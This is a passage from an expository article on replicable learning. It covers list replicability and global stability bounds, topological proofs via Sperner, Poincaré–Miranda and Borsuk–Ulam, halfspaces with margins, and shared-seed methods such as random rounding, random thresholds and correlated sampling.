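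How much data the shortest list requires depends on how far η lies above 1/(L + 1). If η is 0.2501 instead of 0.31, a list of three is still possible in principle, but the laboratory has to distinguish a probability of 0.2501 from one of 0.25. By the calculation above, that takes about 1.3 billion batches instead of 3,600. A laboratory that accepts a list of four can set its cutoff between 0.2 and 0.2501 and needs only a little over 5,000 batches.

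A best level of zero corresponds to an infinite LR, either because no finite list exists at some fixed α or because a finite list exists at every α but its length grows without limit as α shrinks. Blondal, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Stability and List-Replicability for Agnostic Learners*, extend the conversion between lists and heavy hitters to cases where both may depend on α, again with some loss of accuracy. In the realizable setting, nobody has found a class that requires different list lengths at two values of α below 1/2, and *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* poses as an open question whether one exists.

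### Raising the chance of landing in the list

More runs cannot in general make one output dominate, but they can make an algorithm more likely to return an output on its list. Suppose the list has two accepted outputs, and the algorithm returns one of them with probability 75% and something else, possibly wrong, the rest of the time. One of the two then has probability at least 37.5%, while all other outputs together have 25%. If we run the algorithm on many batches and return the most common result, it will almost always be one of the two.

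The same method works whenever the output lies in a list of L outputs with probability above L/(L + 1). Some listed output then has probability above 1/(L + 1), and all the unlisted ones together have less than that. Goldreich's definition leaves a small margin by requiring (L + 1)/(L + 2), which is 3/4 for a list of two. His bound on the number of runs grows with the sixth power of L but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so when the list is short, even a very small δ needs relatively few runs.

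No method can, in general, raise the share of runs covered by L outputs to nearly 100% if that share starts below L/(L + 1). For example, if a task has an LR of 3, some algorithm almost always returns one of three outputs, and the two most likely of them cover nearly 2/3 of its runs on every distribution. If a method could raise that share to nearly 100%, the task would have an LR of 2, which contradicts its LR of 3.

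### Collisions and private coins

The same numbers illustrate the result of Hopkins and Moran that heavy hitters and collisions have the same best level. Suppose the algorithm at level 0.31 also errs with probability at most 1%. The most common result of 3,600 batches is then, with probability at least 99%, one of at most three outputs. All three are correct without any test, because each appears far more often than the algorithm errs. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities with which the new algorithm returns them, two runs agree with probability at least

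p₁² + p₂² + p₃² ≥ 0.99²/3 ≈ 0.327.

The sum of squares is smallest when the three are equal. With more batches the bound approaches 1/3, and the same argument gives 1/L for a list of L outputs.

This argument works for any statistical task and doesn't loosen the accuracy requirement, but it needs an algorithm whose output is usually accurate. Some definitions of global stability don't guarantee this, because they require only the heavy hitter to be accurate. For classification, Blondal, Gao and colleagues fix the problem by having the learner compare its output's loss with that of the hypothesis that fits the data best, and return the latter if its own output is clearly worse.

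An algorithm can drop its private coins by returning its most likely output for each sample, and it still almost always stays in its list. Suppose the list has three outputs, and call a sample bad if its most likely output is not on the list. On a bad sample, this unlisted output is at least as likely as each of the three listed ones, so the randomized algorithm leaves the list with probability at least 1/4. If it leaves the list with probability at most 0.1% overall, at most 0.4% of samples can be bad, so the deterministic algorithm stays in the list at least 99.6% of the time. In general, Hopkins and Moran bound the probability of a bad sample by 2γ/η, where γ is the probability that the randomized algorithm leaves the list.

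Private coins therefore never raise the best level of global stability, although they can save computing time, because finding the most likely output exactly may require running the algorithm with every possible string of coin flips, about a trillion runs for 40 flips. But an algorithm that replicates 99% of the time with a shared seed on a non-trivial task must lose that guarantee if its randomness is removed, because of the one-half limit.

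### The price of a short list

A laboratory estimating the biases of d coins to within ε can round each estimate separately. Each coin then has up to two likely values, so the list can have 2ᵈ members, which is more than a million for 20 coins. The total number of flips is about d/ε², the same as when replication is not required. Dixon and colleagues instead round all the estimates together, which shortens the list to d + 1, or 21 for 20 coins. They prove that no shorter list is possible.

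Chen, Bastan and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Price of List Replicability* that any algorithm with this shortest list needs about d²/ε² flips in total, and they give an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The method of Dixon and colleagues uses about d³/ε². A list of length k between d + 1 and 2ᵈ requires about d²/(ε² log k) flips. Because k enters only through its logarithm, even a list of d¹⁰ outputs saves no more than logarithmic factors over the shortest one. The laboratory can get back to about d/ε² flips only with a list whose length is exponential in the number of coins.

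## Which tasks have a ceiling below one half?

An algorithm needs a list of two outputs for one coin and 21 for 20 coins, so the best levels of global stability are 1/2 and 1/21. Theorists find such ceilings by determining how many different outputs an accurate algorithm must use on nearly identical distributions.

Chase and colleagues picture this as colouring a map. Each distribution is a point on the map, and total variation distance measures how far apart two points are. The colour of a point is the output the algorithm returns most often on samples from that distribution. If the algorithm has lists of length L, a small enough change in the distribution leaves the unlisted outputs rarer than the most frequent listed one. Nearby distributions therefore take their colours from the same list, so at most L colours appear close to any point.

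For a finite class, the converse also holds. Suppose that for every accuracy parameter we can colour each distribution with a hypothesis that is accurate for it, so that at most L colours appear within some fixed distance of any distribution. With enough data, the sample frequencies form a distribution close to the true one. The learner returns that distribution's colour, which gives it a list of length L. The list replicability number LR of a finite class is therefore the number of colours that must meet somewhere, even in the best colouring.

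### Several coins

For one coin, the map is the line from 0 to 1. Each colour represents an estimate that must be within ε of every bias it covers, so no single colour can cover the whole line. Two colours meet at each border. For two coins, the map is a square. Rounding each bias separately divides the square into a grid, in which four cells meet at each corner. If we shift every other row by half a cell, as in a brick wall, only three cells meet at any corner.

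Dixon and colleagues use a d-dimensional version of the brick wall, in which at most d + 1 cells meet, and round to the centre of a cell. For two coins and ε = 0.1, the cells are 0.1 wide and the procedure first estimates each bias to within 0.025. The estimates almost always fall in a square window 0.05 wide around the true biases, which touches at most three cells. With d coins, the window can be at most 1/d as wide as a cell, so the first estimates must be accurate to within ε/(2d).

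A relative of Sperner's lemma, a classical result about colourings, shows that no other arrangement does better. If we divide the d-dimensional unit cube into pieces that are all less than 1 wide in every direction, then some point has at least d + 1 pieces arbitrarily close to it. When ε is below 1/2, the colours of an estimation procedure divide the cube in this way, because two collections of coins with the same favoured estimate differ in each bias by at most 2ε, which is less than 1.

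Suppose the procedure had lists of length k, with k at most d. On every collection of coins, the favoured estimate has probability at least (1 − δ)/k, which is more than 1/(k + 1) when δ is small. Near the special point there are k + 1 collections with different favoured estimates. If these collections are close enough to the special point, each of their favoured estimates also has probability above 1/(k + 1) there. The k + 1 probabilities then add up to more than one, which is impossible. When k = 1, this argument proves the one-half limit.

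The bound for coins also applies to some classification problems. In these problems, a learner can find an accurate hypothesis from d averages chosen in advance, such as the fraction of patients who have a reading above 150 and are at risk. Dixon and colleagues show that such a learner needs a list of at most d + 1 hypotheses, because it can round the averages as if they were coin biases.

Chen and colleagues prove that short lists require extra data, using a version of the lemma that counts the colours within a definite distance. For 1,000 coins, some collection has more than 1,001 colours among the collections whose biases all lie within 0.042ε of its own. An algorithm with lists of 1,001 outputs must therefore react to differences much smaller than its allowed error, which takes more flips.

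### The instability witness

The earlier argument about classifiers varied a single number t until the learner was evenly split on one disputed example. With k disputed examples there are k such numbers, so the argument uses the Poincaré–Miranda theorem instead of the intermediate value theorem.

The theorem concerns k continuous functions g₁, …, gₖ of a point t = (t₁, …, tₖ), where each coordinate lies between −1 and 1. If, for every j, gⱼ is at most 0 whenever tⱼ = −1 and at least 0 whenever tⱼ = 1, then all k functions are zero at some common point. For k = 2, the points t form a square. The zeros of g₁ separate its left side from its right, and the zeros of g₂ separate its bottom from its top, so the two sets must cross. Henri Poincaré conjectured the theorem in 1883, and Carlo Miranda proved it in 1940.

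To apply it, Chase and colleagues look for a structure in the class that they call an instability witness of size k. It has two parts:

- A labelled example called the anchor here, and k pairs of other labelled examples, W(j, −) and W(j, +). Whichever example we choose from each pair, some hypothesis in the class fits all the chosen examples and the anchor.
- A division of the learner's possible outputs into k + 1 groups F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. Every output in F₀ mislabels W(j, −) for all j, and every output in Fⱼ mislabels W(j, +).

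Suppose patients have a reading of 140, 150 or 160, and the class contains every way of labelling the three readings "safe" or "at risk". This class has a witness of size 2. The anchor is a reading of 160 labelled "at risk". The first pair is a reading of 140, labelled "safe" for the minus sign and "at risk" for the plus sign. The second pair is the same for 150. F₀ contains the classifiers that label both 140 and 150 "at risk". F₁ contains those that label 140 "safe", and F₂ contains those that label 140 "at risk" but 150 "safe".

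A witness of size k limits global stability to 1/(k + 1), by the following argument.

1. For each t, let the distribution D_t give probability |tⱼ|/k to W(j, +) if tⱼ is positive and to W(j, −) if it is negative. The anchor gets the rest. Some hypothesis fits all these examples, so D_t is realizable. It also changes continuously with t, because an example has no weight at the moment when its label switches.

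2. Let pⱼ(t) be the probability that the learner's output is in Fⱼ, and let gⱼ = p₀ − pⱼ.

3. When tⱼ = −1, the example W(j, −) has probability 1/k. Every output in F₀ mislabels it and so has loss at least 1/k. A learner whose permitted error is below 1/k almost never returns such an output, so p₀ is close to 0 and gⱼ is at most slightly positive. When tⱼ = 1, the same reasoning shows that pⱼ is close to 0 and gⱼ is at most slightly negative.

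4. Adding a tiny multiple of tⱼ to gⱼ gives it the signs that the theorem requires. At some t, then, p₁, …, pₖ are all almost equal to p₀.

5. Since the k + 1 groups contain every possible output, each has probability close to 1/(k + 1) at this t. No single output can be more likely than its group.

With three readings and free labels, no learner can therefore do better than 1/3 on every distribution.

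The groups only have to cover the outputs the learner may return, so restricting the learner can lower the ceiling. Suppose exactly one of 100 gene variants causes a disease, and the learner sees patients who each carry one variant. A proper learner must name a variant. Chase and colleagues prove that its shortest list has 99 members, which limits its global stability to 1/99. An improper learner may also return "none of them", so it needs only two outputs: the harmful variant if enough patients carry it, and "none of them" otherwise.

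### All labellings of d points

The example with three readings extends to any number of points. A class of VC dimension d can label some set of d points in every possible way. One of these points can serve as the anchor and the other d − 1 can be in dispute, which gives a witness of size d − 1. The LR of the class is therefore at least d, its VC dimension.

For the class of all labellings of d points, LR is exactly d. There are more than a million labellings of 20 points, but Chase and colleagues found a learner that almost always returns one of the same 20 labellings. For a permitted error of ε, the learner works as follows.

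1. Choose a cutoff at random between 0 and ε/(2d).
2. Give every point whose share of the sample reaches the cutoff the label it has in the sample.
3. Label all the other points "at risk".

The points in step 3 are too rare to cause much error. Suppose for now that the sample ranks the points correctly by probability. Then the points that keep their own labels are the k most common, for some k from 1 to d, so there are only d possible outputs. At least one point keeps its label because the most common point makes up at least 1/d of the sample and so always reaches the cutoff.

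Sampling noise may reverse the order of two points with nearly equal probabilities, but this matters only if the cutoff falls in the tiny gap between their shares of the sample, which a random cutoff rarely does. If the cutoff were fixed, ten points might all have a probability equal to it, and noise could then include or exclude them in hundreds of combinations. Since the random cutoff can be private, a deterministic rule can also replace it.

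Step 3 in the proof of the lower bound from the witness needs a permitted error below 1/k, so the proof left open whether a learner that only has to be right 60% of the time could use a much shorter list. In a later paper with Bogdan Chornomaz, Chase and colleagues proved that the list still needs at least d/2 + 1 members at any permitted error below 1/2. *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* raised this to d, so for the class of all labellings, permitting more error within this range does not shorten the list.

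The argument depends on the shape of the set of distributions. Write the labels as +1 and −1, and describe a distribution by d numbers μ₁, …, μ_d, where the size of μᵢ is the probability of point i and its sign is the label. The sizes add up to 1, so for three points the distributions form the surface of an octahedron, and in general they form a (d − 1)-dimensional sphere, up to stretching. A classifier h, which gives point i the label hᵢ, has loss

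(1 − Σ hᵢμᵢ)/2.

This is below 1/2 only where Σ hᵢμᵢ is positive. So the distributions on which h beats a coin flip are an open hemisphere.

Suppose a learner has lists of length L and error below 1/2. For each classifier h, take the set of distributions on which the learner returns h with probability above 1/(L + 1). If outputs outside the list are rare enough, some listed output always has probability above 1/(L + 1), so these sets cover the sphere. Any output that likely is on the list and therefore accurate, so each set lies within the hemisphere of its classifier. By the covering theorem of the 2026 paper, when finitely many open sets cover a (d − 1)-dimensional sphere and each lies in an open hemisphere, some d of them share a point. At that point, d different outputs each have probability above 1/(L + 1), so L must be at least d.

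The proof of the covering theorem uses the Borsuk–Ulam theorem: any continuous map from a sphere to flat space of the same dimension sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. Each set in the cover has a direction, the centre of its hemisphere. The proof moves each point x of the sphere to a weighted average of the directions of the sets that contain it, with weights that change continuously, and then projects that average outward onto the sphere. Those directions are all less than 90 degrees from x, so the point where x ends up is too.

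This map reaches every point of the sphere. If it missed one, we could flatten the rest of the sphere, and by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem the map would send two opposite points to the same place. That place would have to be less than 90 degrees from both, which is impossible. But if at most d − 1 sets overlapped anywhere, the map would send every point to one of finitely many planes (or their higher-dimensional analogues) through the centre of the sphere, each containing the directions of at most d − 1 sets. Finitely many planes cannot fill the sphere, so d sets must overlap somewhere.

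### Thresholds and the spare point

Thresholds on a finite line of points have VC dimension 1 but a list number of 2. The extra output comes from the anchor. If a class has only d points and allows every labelling of them, one of those points must be the anchor, so only d − 1 can be in dispute. If an extra point keeps the same label while the d points take every combination of labels, it can be the anchor. All d points can then be in dispute, and the list needs at least d + 1 members.

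*Simplicial covering dimension of extremal concept classes* (Blondal, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) proved that d + 1 is also enough for a large family of classes, called extremal. A class is extremal if, whenever it can label a set of points in every possible way, it can do so while keeping the labels of all other points fixed. Every extremal class on a finite domain has LR equal to its VC dimension plus one, except the class of all labellings, which leaves no point outside the set it can label in every way. Thresholds are extremal, and so are rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides that classify a finite set of points in the plane, provided no two points share a coordinate. If rectangles can label some four of the points in every possible way, their VC dimension is 4, and they need a list of five when the set contains at least one more point.

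In the same paper, Blondal and colleagues connect LR to the topological definition of dimension, which rests on the same idea as the brick wall. A line has dimension 1 because small patches that cover it must overlap two at a time somewhere, and a plane has dimension 2 because they must overlap three at a time. They apply this definition to the realizable distributions, but treat all distributions that one hypothesis fits perfectly as if they were in the same place. For every class on a finite domain, the resulting dimension is LR − 1.

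For thresholds with finitely many cutoffs, LR stays at 2 as the number of cutoffs grows, while the Littlestone dimension grows as the logarithm of that number. A large Littlestone dimension therefore does not require a long list, but it does mean that the known learner with its slowly rising allowance needs more data. With t cutoffs, the steps in the allowance can be as small as about ε/t², and the learner needs enough data to tell them apart. With a continuum of cutoffs, no sample size is enough, and LR is infinite.

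### Finite classes and the Littlestone dimension

A finite class of m hypotheses always has a list of length m, since a proper learner can only return hypotheses from the class. In their first paper, Chase and colleagues looked for a smaller bound and suggested that LR might be at most a constant times log m, or even at most the VC dimension plus one. Their later paper with Chornomaz refuted both suggestions. The best bound that holds for every class of m hypotheses is 1 + m/2, rounded down.

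The class that needs such a long list consists of m diagnostic rules such that, for any group of them, the population includes a type of patient whom those rules and no others classify as "at risk". The table compares this class with two others of the same size.

| Class of 1,024 hypotheses | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | LR | Best level without a seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on 1,023 points | 1 | 10 | 2 | 1/2 |
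| All labellings of 10 points | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1/10 |
| Rules with every combination of verdicts | 10 | 10 | 513 | 1/513 |

The lower bound of 513 again comes from spheres of distributions, and it holds at any permitted error below 1/2. A learner can keep to 513 outputs by collecting all the rules whose error on the sample is below a small random cutoff. If more than half of the 1,024 rules pass, it returns the majority vote of all 1,024. This vote can be wrong about a patient only if at least one of the passing rules is also wrong, so it is accurate when the cutoff is small enough. If 512 or fewer pass, the learner returns one of them, chosen by a fixed rule that depends only on which ones passed. As the cutoff rises, rules join the passing group in order of their error, so the group almost always takes one of at most 512 forms before the majority vote adds one more output.

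The guess of VC dimension plus one is therefore right for extremal classes but wrong in general. When Blondal and colleagues wrote in November 2025, it was still unknown whether any function of the VC dimension bounds LR for all finite classes. Such a function would have to grow at least exponentially, because the diagnostic rules have VC dimension 10 and LR 513. Blondal and colleagues also point out that such a function would exist if every finite class could be enlarged to an extremal one without raising its VC dimension too much, but whether this is possible is a well-known open question. Thresholds on the whole real line show that the restriction to finite classes is essential.

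The level of global stability that Bun and colleagues reached gives an upper bound on LR that is double exponential in the Littlestone dimension d, 2 to the power 2^O(d). Chase and colleagues first wrote that ideas from a 2021 paper on private learning by Ghazi, Golowich, Kumar and Manurangsi reduce this to 2^O(d²). In their later paper, they state the smaller bound only for a fixed permitted error and note that the dependence on the error is hard to remove. For LR itself, which covers every error, Blondal and colleagues still cite the double exponential. The diagnostic rules show that any such bound must be at least 2^(d−1), so a wide gap remains.

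None of these upper bounds applies to an agnostic learner with an infinite class. Chase and colleagues prove in their later paper that agnostic learning has a finite list number only if the class is finite. For example, if there were infinitely many gene variants and at most one could be harmful, a learner with error-free data would need only two outputs. If the data might contain errors, no finite list would work for every accuracy parameter, and the best level of global stability would drop from 1/2 to zero.

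### Halfspaces with a margin

A halfspace classifier separates points by a flat boundary, such as a line in the plane. In the version with a margin, the data are points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the boundary passes through the centre, and no data point lies within distance γ of it. Each hypothesis is then undefined within γ of its boundary. Such a hypothesis is called partial, and a class of them is a partial class. The loss counts only the points that can occur, but the learner must return a classifier that labels every point.

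The margin makes this an easy problem even in high dimensions. The Perceptron, a classical online learner, makes at most 1/γ² mistakes on such data, so the Littlestone dimension is at most 1/γ² whatever d is. With a margin of 0.1, the Perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, whether the data has three dimensions or a million.

The list number does depend on d. The 2025 paper on the Borsuk–Ulam theorem and large-margin halfspaces proved that it lies between d/2 + 1, rounded up, and d, for every margin between 0 and 1. The lower bound comes from turning an arrow w, perpendicular to the boundary, through all directions. Each w defines a distribution of points drawn uniformly from the part of the sphere outside the band and labeled by their side of the boundary. This distribution changes continuously as w turns. Reversing w flips the label of every point, so no classifier can have an error below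 1/2 on both the original and the reversed distribution.

So each output is accurate only on a set of directions that contains no two opposites. Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues had shown that if finitely many open sets of this kind cover a sphere of dimension n, then some point lies in at least (n + 3)/2 of them, rounded up. The directions w form a sphere of dimension d − 1, which gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, the learner averages many runs of a margin classifier and rounds the average to one of a fixed set of directions, arranged so that at most d of them are likely outputs.

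*Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem* determines the exact list number for many margins γ. If γ is below 1/√2 (about 0.71), the list number is d. If γ is close enough to 1, where how close depends on d, the list number is d/2 + 1, rounded up. In ten dimensions, these values are ten and six. The shorter list requires classifiers that are not halfspaces, because a learner that always returns a halfspace needs d outputs at every margin. It is still not known where the list number changes between these two ranges, or whether it takes every intermediate value.

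These bounds separate global stability from replicability with a shared seed. For ordinary classes, where every hypothesis labels every point, a finite Littlestone dimension guarantees both. With a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 dimensions, the best level of global stability is 1/10,000, and in infinitely many dimensions it is zero. Yet two laboratories with a shared seed can replicate with any failure rate above zero, and the amount of data they need does not depend on the dimension. For example, they can use the seed to choose the same random projection to a low-dimensional space and learn there, since the projection preserves most of the margin.

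The proof for ordinary classes fails here because of the undefined band. The proof works by finding points on which two runs of the learner disagree and adding them to the data with their correct labels. Each added point forces one more mistake, and the Littlestone dimension limits the number of mistakes. For a partial class, the disputed point may lie inside the band, where it has no correct label.

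The result also settled several older questions, most of them about whether one can fill in the undefined labels of a partial class to get an ordinary class that is still easy to learn. For halfspaces with a margin in infinitely many dimensions, every way of filling in the labels gives a class with infinite Littlestone dimension. If the dimension were finite, the ordinary class would have a finite list number, and its learner would also work for the original partial class, which is impossible because the partial class has an infinite list number. This answered a question that Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran raised in 2021. When the margin γ is above 1/√2, the bound 1/γ² on the partial class's Littlestone dimension is below 2, so even a partial class of Littlestone dimension 1 can have infinite dimension however its labels are filled in.

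Another of these questions was a conjecture by Chase and colleagues that, on any finite set of points in d-dimensional space, halfspaces through the origin never need a list longer than d. They had verified it in the plane. The 2025 paper on halfspaces proved it with a learning algorithm, and Blondal and colleagues later gave a purely topological proof, using the fact that these classes are extremal.

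In *Spherical Dimension*, Chornomaz, Moran and Waknine define the spherical dimension of a class as the dimension of the largest sphere that can be mapped continuously into the class's realizable distributions so that opposite points go to distributions with opposite labels. A class with spherical dimension s ≥ 1 needs a list of at least ⌊s/2⌋ + 2 outputs. Blondal and colleagues list as open whether the spherical dimension gives any upper bound on LR.

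It is also unknown whether a finite VC dimension implies a finite spherical dimension. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to asking whether the undefined labels of large-margin halfspaces can be filled in so that at least the VC dimension stays finite. If they can, the resulting classes would have a bounded VC dimension but ever larger spheres as d grows, and no function of the VC dimension could bound the list number of finite classes.

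## How does a shared seed lift replication above one half?

Suppose again that each laboratory must report whether a coin's bias is "low" (at most 0.4) or "high" (at least 0.6), and that the reports should match even when the bias is in between. If both laboratories report "high" when the fraction of heads reaches 0.5, they agree only half the time on a fair coin. Any other fixed cutoff causes the same problem at a different bias. With a shared seed, the laboratories can pick the cutoff at random and still use the same one.

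Let the seed choose among K equally likely cutoffs, evenly spaced between 0.4 and 0.6. For K = 8 the cutoffs are 0.4125, 0.4375 and so on up to 0.5875. Write q₁, …, q_K for the probabilities of reporting "high" with each cutoff at a given bias. Two runs with the k-th cutoff disagree with probability 2q_k(1 − q_k), which is at most 1/2. Averaged over the seed, they disagree with probability

(1/K) Σ 2q_k(1 − q_k).

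Suppose each laboratory flips the coin 10,001 times and the bias is 0.4375, exactly at the second cutoff. If the seed picks that cutoff, the laboratories disagree half the time. Every other cutoff is at least five standard deviations from the bias, so the laboratories would almost certainly agree if the seed picked one of those. Only the second cutoff's term in the sum matters, and the laboratories disagree with probability 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16. Midway between two cutoffs, they disagree only about 0.3% of the time. The lowest probability of agreement is therefore 15/16, or nearly 94%. The reports are still wrong less than 0.1% of the time at biases of 0.4 and 0.6.

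Each of the K cutoffs has its own bad bias, but with enough data no bias is bad for more than one cutoff. The worst-case chance of replication is then about 1 − 1/(2K), which is 1/2 for one cutoff and 3/4 for two. Doubling K halves the distance between cutoffs, so keeping the bad regions apart takes about four times as many flips.

If a reliable algorithm uses K equally likely seeds, two runs that share a seed disagree with probability at least 1/(2K) at some bias. For a fixed seed, the probability of reporting "high" is a continuous function of the bias. If a seed is more often right than wrong at both 0.4 and 0.6, this probability equals 1/2 at some bias in between, where two runs with that seed disagree half the time. That seed comes up with probability 1/K, which gives the bound.

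Zhang uses this argument for a classification problem and shows when such a seed must exist. Suppose the algorithm errs with probability at most δ at each end. The seeds that err at least half the time at 0.4 then have total probability at most 2δ, and the same holds at 0.6. The remaining seeds have total probability at least 1 − 4δ, so at least one exists if δ is below 1/4. Some bound on δ is necessary, because if half of the seeds always gave "high" and the other half always gave "low", the reports would match every time but be wrong half the time.

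Giving the seeds unequal probabilities hardly reduces the failure rate. With at most K possible seeds, the most likely reliable seed has probability at least (1 − 4δ)/K, so the failure rate is at least (1 − 4δ)/(2K) however much data the laboratories collect. Getting the failure rate down to 1% takes about 50 seeds.

### Rounding to a random grid

Impagliazzo and colleagues use the same idea to estimate the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of patients who respond to a drug. Let τ be the tolerance, ρ the failure rate and δ the permitted probability that the estimate is off by more than τ, with ρ greater than 2δ. The procedure has four steps.

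1. Set the cell width w = 2τ/(1 + ρ − 2δ).
2. Use the seed to draw an offset uniformly between 0 and w. Cut the range from 0 to 1 at the offset and then at every further multiple of w.
3. Take enough data for the sample average to be within τ′ = τ(ρ − 2δ)/(1 + ρ − 2δ) of the true average, except with probability δ.
4. Return the midpoint of the cell that contains the sample average.

The result is within the tolerance whenever step 3 succeeds, because the midpoint is at most w/2 from the sample average and τ′ + w/2 = τ. Step 3 succeeds in both laboratories with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and their sample averages are then at most 2τ′ apart. The boundaries are w apart and randomly positioned, so one of them separates the two averages with probability at most 2τ′/w = ρ − 2δ. Step 3 fails in at least one laboratory with probability at most 2δ, so the probability that the two results differ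 is at most ρ.

For τ = 0.1, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the cells are about 0.185 wide and the sample average must be within τ′ ≈ 0.0074 of the true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2τ′²) ≈ 48,300 samples are enough. Without the replication requirement, the sample average only has to be within 0.1, and about 265 samples are enough. The procedure uses more than nine tenths of the tolerance for rounding, which allows wide cells but requires a very accurate sample average.

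Suppose the true average is 0.5 and the laboratories find 0.497 and 0.503. An offset of 0.05 puts boundaries near 0.420 and 0.606, so both laboratories return the midpoint, 0.513. If the offset is 0.13, a boundary falls almost exactly at 0.5, and they return different midpoints. The seed determines the offset, and offsets that cause disagreement are rare for every true average.

The 10% bound is conservative because the proof treats the two sample averages as always being as far apart as allowed. For a fair coin, two averages of 48,300 flips differ by about 0.0026 on average. The actual failure rate is this average difference divided by the cell width, or about 1.4%, and larger errors add almost nothing.

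The grid also works when the two populations differ slightly. If the true averages in two hospitals differ by 0.01, the failure rate rises by at most 0.01/0.185, or about five percentage points. For replicable algorithms in general, *Stability is Stable* (2023) gives only a bound that weakens as the sample grows, because a larger sample makes it easier to tell two populations apart.

Lowering δ in this procedure takes many more samples, because ln(2/δ) multiplies a sample count that is already large. Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Replicable Composition* by combining a replicable estimate with an ordinary one. To estimate an average to within 0.1, a laboratory can first compute a replicable estimate with a tolerance of 0.05 and a modest chance of error. It then computes an ordinary average from fresh data, accurate to within 0.0125 except with a tiny probability.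 If the two are within 0.075 of each other, the laboratory returns the replicable estimate. Otherwise, it returns the ordinary average.

A replicable estimate that is within 0.05 of the truth passes this check, and any estimate that passes is within 0.0875 of the truth. So two laboratories that start with the same good estimate both keep it. Only the ordinary average needs extra data to make errors very rare, and the amount of extra data doesn't depend on ρ.

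### Finding common items with a random threshold

Suppose a hospital wants to list every diagnosis that accounts for at least 20% of its cases. If one diagnosis accounts for exactly 20%, it will appear on lists made from some samples of cases but not others. Impagliazzo and colleagues solve this problem by drawing the threshold at random from a range around the target, here 15% to 25%.

1. Draw a first sample and write down every diagnosis in it. For a failure rate of 10%, 40 cases are enough to include, with high probability, every diagnosis with a share of at least 15%.
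2. Estimate the share of each diagnosis on the list from a much larger fresh sample.
3. Use the seed to draw the threshold, and remove every diagnosis whose estimated share is below it.

The first step lets the algorithm handle infinitely many possible items, because the laboratory only has to estimate the shares of those on its list. The two laboratories may start with different rare diagnoses, but the third step removes them.

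At most six diagnoses can have a share of 15% or more. If every estimate is within 0.05 percentage points of the truth, the laboratories can disagree about a diagnosis only when the threshold falls within 0.05 points of its true share. For six diagnoses, these ranges cover at most 0.6 points of the ten-point range in which the seed sets the threshold. The final lists therefore match with probability at least 94%, minus the small chance that an estimate is less accurate than assumed. Both lists contain every diagnosis above 25% and none below 15%, and the threshold determines which of those in between are included.

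For a target share v and a range from v − ε to v + ε, Impagliazzo and colleagues use about 1/(ρε(v − ε))² samples, up to logarithmic factors. Banihashem and colleagues cite a later bound of about log(1/β)/(vε²ρ²), where β is the error probability. They replace it with about 1/(vε²ρ²) + log(1/β)/ε², so lowering β no longer increases the term that depends on ρ.

### From a modest failure rate to a small one

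With a shared seed, more data can turn a low level of agreement into a high one, which is not possible in general without the seed. Impagliazzo and colleagues do this with the heavy-hitters algorithm. Suppose two runs of a learner with the same seed disagree 10% of the time. Then for at least 60% of seeds, some output has probability 0.75 or more. Otherwise, more than 40% of seeds would each lead to disagreement more than a quarter of the time, and the overall disagreement rate would exceed 10%.

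The laboratories cannot rely on the most common output under one seed, because that seed may be one of the 40% without a dominant output. They must all reject the same bad seeds, so they share a series of seeds for the original learner and try them in order. For each seed, a laboratory runs the learner on many fresh batches of data and checks whether any output's share of the runs reaches a random threshold between 0.5 and 0.75. It returns the first output that passes, or reports failure if none passes under any seed.

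The threshold is above one half, so at most one output can pass under each seed. If the most likely output has probability above 0.75, it passes in both laboratories, and if it has probability below 0.5, nothing passes in either. In between, the laboratories almost always agree because the shared threshold is unlikely to fall close to the output's true probability. They therefore skip the same seeds and stop at the same one. With ten seeds, the chance that none has an output of probability 0.75 or more is at most 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000.

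The theorem requires the original failure rate to be below 1/4 by some fixed margin and the original learner to be accurate already. If the learner errs with probability 1%, at most 2% of seeds can produce a wrong output with probability above one half. At least about 60% of seeds return something, so the first output that passes is wrong with probability up to about 0.02/0.6, or a little over 3%. In general, if the original error probability is β and the new failure rate is ρ′, the new error probability is at most a constant times β + ρ′.

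If the original learner needs m samples, the new one needs about m/ρ′², times logarithmic factors and a factor that grows as the original failure rate approaches 1/4. The same method can start from any failure rate below 1/2 if the learner errs rarely enough. But when the failure rate is close to 1/2, only a small share of seeds may have an output with probability clearly above 1/2, so the laboratories have to try many more seeds.

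### Drawing the same item from similar distributions

Correlated sampling is a more general way to use a seed. One party knows a probability distribution P, and another knows a distribution Q. They share random bits but cannot communicate. Each must draw an item from its own distribution, and the two items should match as often as possible.

*Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019) describes the simplest case, in which two parties each simulate a biased coin. Both use the same random number between 0 and 1 and report heads if it is at most their own coin's bias. If the biases are 0.5 and 0.6, the reports differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6, or 10% of the time. With separate random numbers, they would differ half the time.

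With more than two items, the shared seed supplies an endless series of random pairs, each containing an item and a number between 0 and 1, both drawn uniformly. The first party returns the item from the first pair whose number is below the probability P gives that item. The second party does the same with Q. Each party therefore returns each item with the probability its own distribution gives it.

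Suppose P gives three items the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Q gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The total area below both marks is 0.9, and the area below at least one is 1.1. If the first point below at least one mark is below both, the two parties return the same item. This happens with probability 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, so they agree at least that often. Separate draws would match only 36% of the time.

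For distributions at total variation distance Δ, the two areas are 1 − Δ and 1 + Δ, so the parties disagree with probability at most 2Δ/(1 + Δ). A single person who knew both distributions could reduce this probability to Δ. Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues (2016) prove in *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* that two parties who each know only their own distribution cannot guarantee a probability below 2Δ/(1 + Δ) for all pairs at distance up to Δ.

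In the hard case, each party receives its own random subset of a long list and must name an item in it. Each subset includes each item independently with probability p = 1 − Δ. The parties' best strategy is to agree on an order in advance and name the first item they have. They both name item i with probability (1 − p)^(2(i − 1)) · p². Summing over a long list gives p/(2 − p) = (1 − Δ)/(1 + Δ). The uniform distributions on the two subsets are at a distance close to Δ, so a better sampling method would contradict this bound.

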